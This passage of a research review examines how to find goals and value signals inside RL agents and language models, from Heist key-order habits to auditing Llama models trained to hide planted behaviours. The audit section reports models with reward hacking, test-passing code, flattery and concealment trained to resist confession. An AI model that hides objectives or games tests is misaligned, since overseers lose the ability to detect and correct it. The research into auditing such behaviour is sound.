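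Mini and colleagues therefore found where the network represents a target and showed that this representation affects behaviour. They did not look for a representation of a route to either target, or of a value assigned to such a route. The agent may also have had little need to learn to plan, since, as Garriga-Alonso said on AXRP, it can mostly go up and to the right and correct its mistakes.

### Three keys and a gem

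Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a game with more targets. An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Even in training, the goal of collecting keys and opening chests didn't perfectly match the goal of only opening chests. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent rewarded for both would collect keys somewhat too early on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but would otherwise behave much the same. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even if that goal only nearly matches the right one in training.

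Other researchers studied how an agent chooses between targets in the related game Heist. In full levels, the agent needs blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers, a third as many as the cheese network, and tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks. The three keys and the gem were each in a different arm, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem.

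With the locks removed, the agent went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. The researchers had hoped to study how it weighs up its targets, but found a strong habit of following the order from training. The locks had enforced that order, so during training the habit led to the same behaviour as a preference for the quickest way to the gem.

The network used the same channels for different objects. When the researchers swapped the object at the end of a corridor, the activations in these channels followed almost the same course over time, but at a different overall level. The researchers therefore tried adding the same constant to every activation in a layer.

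| Layer | Constant added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth convolutional layer | None | Blue key, 93% |
| Fourth convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Fourth convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key, 75% |

The constants changed the agent's target, but it could still find its way around. Researchers can't turn the constants up or down like a score, though. Steering the agent to the red key requires a negative constant in one layer and a positive one in another, and the researchers couldn't predict which value would lead to which object.

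They propose that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. Adding a positive constant would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This explains the switch to green but not why negative constants lead to red.

To test the explanation, the researchers set the activations to zero over three arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever objects were in the other three. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas many of the edits to single locations needed extreme values. However, zeroing three arms leaves only one marked target, so it doesn't show how the network ranks alternatives. The Sokoban edits that marked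 the short route "never" have the same limitation. A better test would leave two arms marked and change only the strength of the marks, to see whether the agent's choice changes.

Probes on the second layer identified the current target with 97% accuracy, but the direction of the next move with only 43% accuracy, where chance is 25%. This could mean that the network chooses a target before it works out a route, which would rule out choosing the target by comparing route lengths. But in normal play, the keys still on the board determine the next target, so the probe may only have detected which keys were left. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one small network, and other networks may handle the game differently.

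### Reading a critic

None of these agents provided a number that researchers could read as the value of a target. A critic does provide values, and *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tested what one critic had learned. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. Each achievement earns 1 point the first time in an episode, and each change in health adds or subtracts 0.1.

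The researchers changed single items in the agent's observations, kept everything else the same, and compared the critic's values with the ranking that the game's rules imply. For example, an agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, so they made four versions of each situation, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The diamond would raise the value either way if the critic had only learned that diamonds are good, while the version with both items should have the highest value if it had learned the rule.

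The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often random values would produce the expected order.

| What the researchers changed | Expected order | Critic | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest with both | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest with both | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Higher when ripe | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory from early or late in the game | Lower with the late inventory, both early and late in the game | 89.06% | 25% |
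| Water in view, thirst and health | Water adds most when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 82.25% | Under 25% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the game. The diamond result shows that the critic combines two facts instead of adding a bonus for each. But the diamond, iron and plant tests used moments just before the agent collected the item, so the critic can pass them by detecting that a reward is one step away, without predicting a longer sequence of events. All the results also come from a single training run.

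The inventory result shows how easily one could misread such a critic as a list of the agent's goals. The critic usually gives a lower value when the agent has more tools, because each achievement gives reward only once and an agent with more tools has probably collected many of those rewards already. An agent that simply moved to the highest-value state would therefore avoid making a pickaxe.

To choose well, the agent would have to add the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(s′), for each action. Suppose the current value is 5 and making a pickaxe earns 1 point but lowers the value to 4.2. Naderi and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, so making the pickaxe scores 1 + 0.99 × 4.2 ≈ 5.16, while waiting scores 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 if nothing else changes. The critic estimates V only for the current state. The agent would also need to predict r and s′ for each of its 17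 actions, and the study doesn't show that it does.

As in the Sokoban network, the critic's estimate helps to train the policy but isn't used to choose actions. The policy and the critic can learn different things, as with Leela's policy and value heads. In CoinRun, the critic's value peaked just before the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. An agent following that critic would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but the actual agent went through the wall all 114 times.

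In Crafter, the critic and the policy often do agree. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which ends the game without a penalty, whereas it loses points when its health drops. In about 72% of these cases, the critic's value was negative just before the agent entered the lava, meaning that the critic predicted more losses than gains from playing on. In the other 28%, the critic predicted no net loss, and the agent perhaps walked in by accident. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers retrained the agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. These results fit a policy that compares the value of continuing with zero, but they fit equally well with one that learned from the same rewards to enter lava when food or water runs low.

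Naderi and colleagues recorded how their edits changed the critic's values, but not how they changed the policy's choices. In every ripe-plant test, for example, the agent was about to eat the plant. Running the policy on the version with the unripe plant would show whether the agent still tries to eat it. Even if the policy and the critic changed together, they might have learned the same rule separately. To rule this out, researchers would have to edit the activations that carry the critic's estimate and see whether the agent acts differently.

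## Planted objectives and value signals in language models

In Crafter, researchers could check the critic's values against the rules of the game. They have no known answer to check against when they study the selection rule of an ordinary network. Some researchers therefore train a language model towards an objective or behaviour they have chosen, then test whether investigators who haven't been told what it is can discover it.

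For a 2025 audit, Marks and colleagues planted a reward-hacking objective in a model, so that it pursued high scores in ways its trainers would not want, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors detected it. People can't audit the same model again once they know its objective, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an AI agent audit them.

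### Audits with a known answer

Each main model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One always flatters the user, another withholds information from users who might harm animals, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

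The researchers then trained the models not to confess. Half of the models learned only from examples of answers that did not confess. The other half trained with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

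| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They reached these figures only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, and without those prompts they did no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

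Tools that read or edit activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents but not with KTO. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in some cases. On one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Features related to AI governance raised that to 8, and several other tools raised it to 14 or 15.

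In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, because the planted behaviour was to write programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A tool can therefore find the right information without leading an investigator to the right hypothesis.

These results give a detection rate, which most interpretability tools lack. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had trained on conversations and with KTO. With the 50% starting probability and 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, an audit that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour only to 45%. The real false-alarm rate could be much higher, because each audit produces ten guesses and a real auditor has no answer key to show which one is right.

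The known answer also describes only behaviour. Training on conversations in which an assistant flatters people could produce a model that compares possible replies by how flattering they are, or one that has simply acquired a habit of flattery. An auditor who writes "this model flatters users" succeeds in both cases. Researchers can therefore use these models to test tools that look for unwanted behaviour, but not to check whether a tool detects selecting objectives, because nobody knows whether the models contain any.

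### Traces of the training data

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because each one trained on a narrow set of data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had shown how much such training can give away. Finetuning is further training of an existing model, and their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the model before and after it. The method has four steps:

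1. Run both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. For each position j, subtract one version's activations from the other's and average over the texts: δ̄ⱼ = mean(hⱼ^finetuned − hⱼ^original).
3. Insert the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and see which tokens it produces.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

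The differences reveal the subject of the finetuning even though the web texts are unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, the third step produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and its answer mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had been finetuned for. Some of the models had been given false facts, and some had been trained on bad medical or financial advice. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified more specific details for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent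 did so for 1%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by keeping "cake" slightly active all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations along δ̄ with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the finetuning data in all three models they tried. In two of them, it also improved predictions of ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were an overfitted bias. In the third, predictions of ordinary text changed about as much as they did under control edits.

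Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten finetuning texts had a large effect, and with equal amounts, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for finding the broad subject. But mixing also made models learn the planted facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on an objective that arose during ordinary training.

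The "finetuning objective" that Minder and colleagues' agent looks for is the subject or purpose of the training data. A model that has learned false facts about cakes has a finetuning objective in this sense even if it doesn't select between plans.

### Knowing, preferring and choosing

Other researchers look inside ordinary language models for a quantity that works like a reward or a value, which would be more general than a planted behaviour. Such a quantity could do at least three things that are easy to confuse.

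A language model that reads the rules of Sokoban may represent the fact that each step deducts 0.1 points, which is knowledge of what is rewarded. If someone describes two routes and asks which it would take, it may reliably name the shorter one, which is a preference in the limited sense that its answers follow a pattern. We cannot infer from either how the model chooses its moves when it plays the game. It would have a selecting objective only if it worked out several routes itself and used a score for their outcomes to pick one.

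### A reward derived from the probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward.

The argument treats writing as a game. The state s is the text so far, an action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the text with that token added. Consider a player who wants reward but also keeps some variety in its actions. In the theory of such players, the best policy chooses each action with probability

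π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)),

where Q is the expected future reward, including a bonus for variety. A language model turns its logits, the scores its output head gives to tokens, into probabilities with the same formula. *LC-ERD* (2026) sets out the next step. Finding the Q function that best explains a set of expert demonstrations has the same solutions as training a model to predict the next token, so the logits f can be read as Q values. If future rewards aren't discounted, the reward for a token is its Q value minus the value of the state that follows:

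r(s, a) = f(s, a) − log Σ_b exp(f(s′, b)).

For example, suppose a token has a logit of 2 and only two tokens can follow it, each with a logit of 1. The next state has a value of log(2e) ≈ 1.69, so the reward is 0.31. Now add 3 to both of the later logits. Each later token still has a probability of 50%, so the model's text doesn't change, but the reward for the first token falls to −2.69. Shifts like this are a form of the potential-based shaping described earlier, so next-token training doesn't determine them. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which derives a similar reward from finetuned models, uses shaping to remove the value term.

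A more serious objection is that the construction works for any set of probabilities. If the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, every state has a value of zero and each token's reward is the logarithm of its own probability. A table of how often each word follows another would therefore have an endogenous reward too, although nobody would say it has goals. This is close to the degenerate explanations Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

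*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the proof also assumes the training data are near-optimal demonstrations. If they roughly are, the derived reward may be useful for judging text or for further training, because it summarises which text the data favour. At most, we can learn from it what is rewarded. Editing the reward can't support a stronger claim, because the reward is not a separate quantity in the network. The only way to change it is to change the logits, and raising a token's logit makes the token more likely whether or not the logit represents a value.

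### Signals that follow reward

Features inside the model are better candidates, since researchers can remove them and see what happens. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that many reinforcement learning algorithms use. The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things turn out than expected:

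δ = r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

Suppose a learner values going left at 2. Going left earns no immediate reward, but it leads to a place where the best action is worth 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. If the learning rate is 0.1, the learner raises its estimate by a tenth of the error, to 2.25.

Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first choice, left or right, led to one of two states without reward, and a second choice of left or right then earned points. The prompt included an instruction to maximise reward and the results of earlier rounds. The model often learned the best route. A Q-learning algorithm, which takes later rewards into account, described the model's choices better than a version based only on immediate rewards.

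In the 34th of the model's 80 layers, one sparse-autoencoder feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's error, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model earned less and its choices fit Q-learning less well. Setting the layer's least correlated feature to zero did not worsen the fit.

Two further experiments in the same study make it harder to call the signal the model's own reward. In one, the model had to predict the moves of another agent that was learning to cross a grid. Features tracked that agent's errors even more clearly, with correlations of at least 0.75, and removing four of them made the predictions worse. A model can evidently keep track of another agent's rewards. In the other experiment, the model learned the layout of a graph without rewards, and similar error signals appeared. The features may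 therefore be part of a general way of learning from surprises.

In the game, the model used information about rewards to decide how to act. But a Q-learner stores only a number for each action and doesn't need to represent where the action leads, so a good fit to Q-learning is not evidence that the model compared plans. Removing the feature also made the model play worse in general. If raising the estimate for one route made the model switch to it, that would be evidence that the model uses a score to choose between routes.

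Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models that answer mathematics questions. They define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will go on to get the question right:

V(s) = E[r | s], with r = 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

They trained a small network to predict this from the activations, then kept only the inputs with the largest weights. Less than 1% of the activations in a layer predicted success about as well as all of them, even before the model had written anything. The researchers call these "value neurons". They call another small set "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In the examples they show, these activations rise when the model finds a key step and fall when it makes a reasoning mistake.

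To test whether the model depends on the value neurons, one experiment set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Layer | Accuracy with value neurons at zero | With random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The unedited model scored 75.2%. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also hurt performance on two other reasoning tests but hardly affected factual recall.

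These large effects show only that the model needs these activations. A few activations in a language model can be far larger than the rest, and losing them might ruin a long calculation whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues name this as a possible confound and question whether training the probe on different answers would pick out the same neurons, so they call their causal evidence preliminary.

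Even a reliable estimate of success would only measure how the current attempt is going. It is a single number for the current state, like the critic's in Sokoban, and could largely reflect how hard the question is. Xu and colleagues also use the dopamine neurons to guide a search through possible answers. Similarly, *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains classifiers to read reward signals from a model's activations and uses them to improve its reasoning. In such systems, as in Leela's search, researchers added the selection rule.

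### Preferences that fit a score

Scoring each of several options is closer to having an objective that chooses between plans than making a single value estimate for the current state is. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce its effect on the answers.

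They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Their model gives every outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

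Such scores fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle that no set of scores could fit, which is evidence against Hudson's idea of comparing without scores, at least for these questions. But a fitted score can describe choices that a network makes in some other way. For example, a model would also answer consistently if it always chose the outcome that people in its training data spoke of more warmly.

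Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations as it read each outcome. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. But a probe could be detecting descriptive facts about an outcome, such as whether it involves money or people being hurt.

Some of their most striking results depend on the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this by fitting a curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utilities for N lives in each country, then finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between b₂ and b₁ gives a rate of about ten to one, and a gap of 3 gives about twenty to one. Small errors in the fitted gap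 can therefore cause large errors in the exchange rate.

Two other tests come closer to planning. In the first, the models valued intermediate states roughly by how likely they were to lead to good final states, and larger models did this more consistently. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. This could mean that a model works out where a state leads, or that it has learned from text which situations usually turn out well. In the second, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The preferences therefore carry over to free-text answers, but the models were still only describing what they would do.

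### Editing a preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether changing such a score changes the choice. They had models choose which of two tasks to carry out and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities and used the probe's weights as a "preference vector". On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

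To check whether the probe was only detecting what a task was about, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations of a separate model that encodes the content of text. The second probe predicted the utilities less well. In a stronger test, they kept the task the same and changed the preference. They took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each. With Gemma in its normal role as an assistant, the first probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the first probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. The second probe didn't reverse its ranking.

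The researchers then added the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the direction of the edit. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Each option has its own number, and editing these numbers before the model chooses reverses the choice. This is the only language model study in this section in which researchers edited a separate score for each option.

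But it is unclear exactly what the number measures. The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, and steering with it can make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The vector might represent something like general approval or willingness. When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its score reliably made the model avoid it, while raising its score had only a small effect. They suggest that most harmless tasks already score near the top of the range. It's also possible that the negative edit marks a task as something to refuse, more than it lowers the task's rank.

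The result also depends on the model. In Qwen, the probe was more accurate than in Gemma, but steering with it produced no similar swing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) offers one possible reason. For concepts such as truthfulness, it compares a probe's direction with the difference between the average activations for the two classes. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of an edit that lies along this difference, so that

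effect of probe direction / effect of difference ≈ (a_probe / a_difference) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions and each a is the largest push possible within a fixed limit on side effects. The cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe's direction. The formula then gives the probe about a third to two thirds of the effect. An accurate probe can therefore point in a poor direction for steering, and Qwen may have a usable score that this probe missed. A loss of that size would not by itself explain why the swing disappeared, though. Gilg and colleagues note that Qwen also has a different architecture, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.

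An edit can also change a model's choice without changing the score it gives any option. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a language model answers a question from one of two documents, and a single direction in its activations indicates which one. Without steering, a Qwen model used the second document in 51.5% of cases. Steering one way along this direction raised the figure to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. But the direction has a single value for the pair of documents rather than one for each, so it may only represent which document the model has chosen.

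The preference vector avoids this problem because researchers can edit each option separately. But the options are tasks written into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate them. The model's score for a task may also depend on the wording rather than on the outcome it predicts. Gilg and colleagues could test this with pairs of tasks that read almost the same but lead to different results, such as deleting a folder that has a backup and deleting one that doesn't.

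To test whether the same score selects between plans, researchers would need a model that holds two plans of its own. They would have to locate each plan separately, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "rabbit" and "habit", and add the preference vector to the activations for only one. If the model switched to that plan while both remained readable, the score it gives to options in a prompt would also help determine what it does next.
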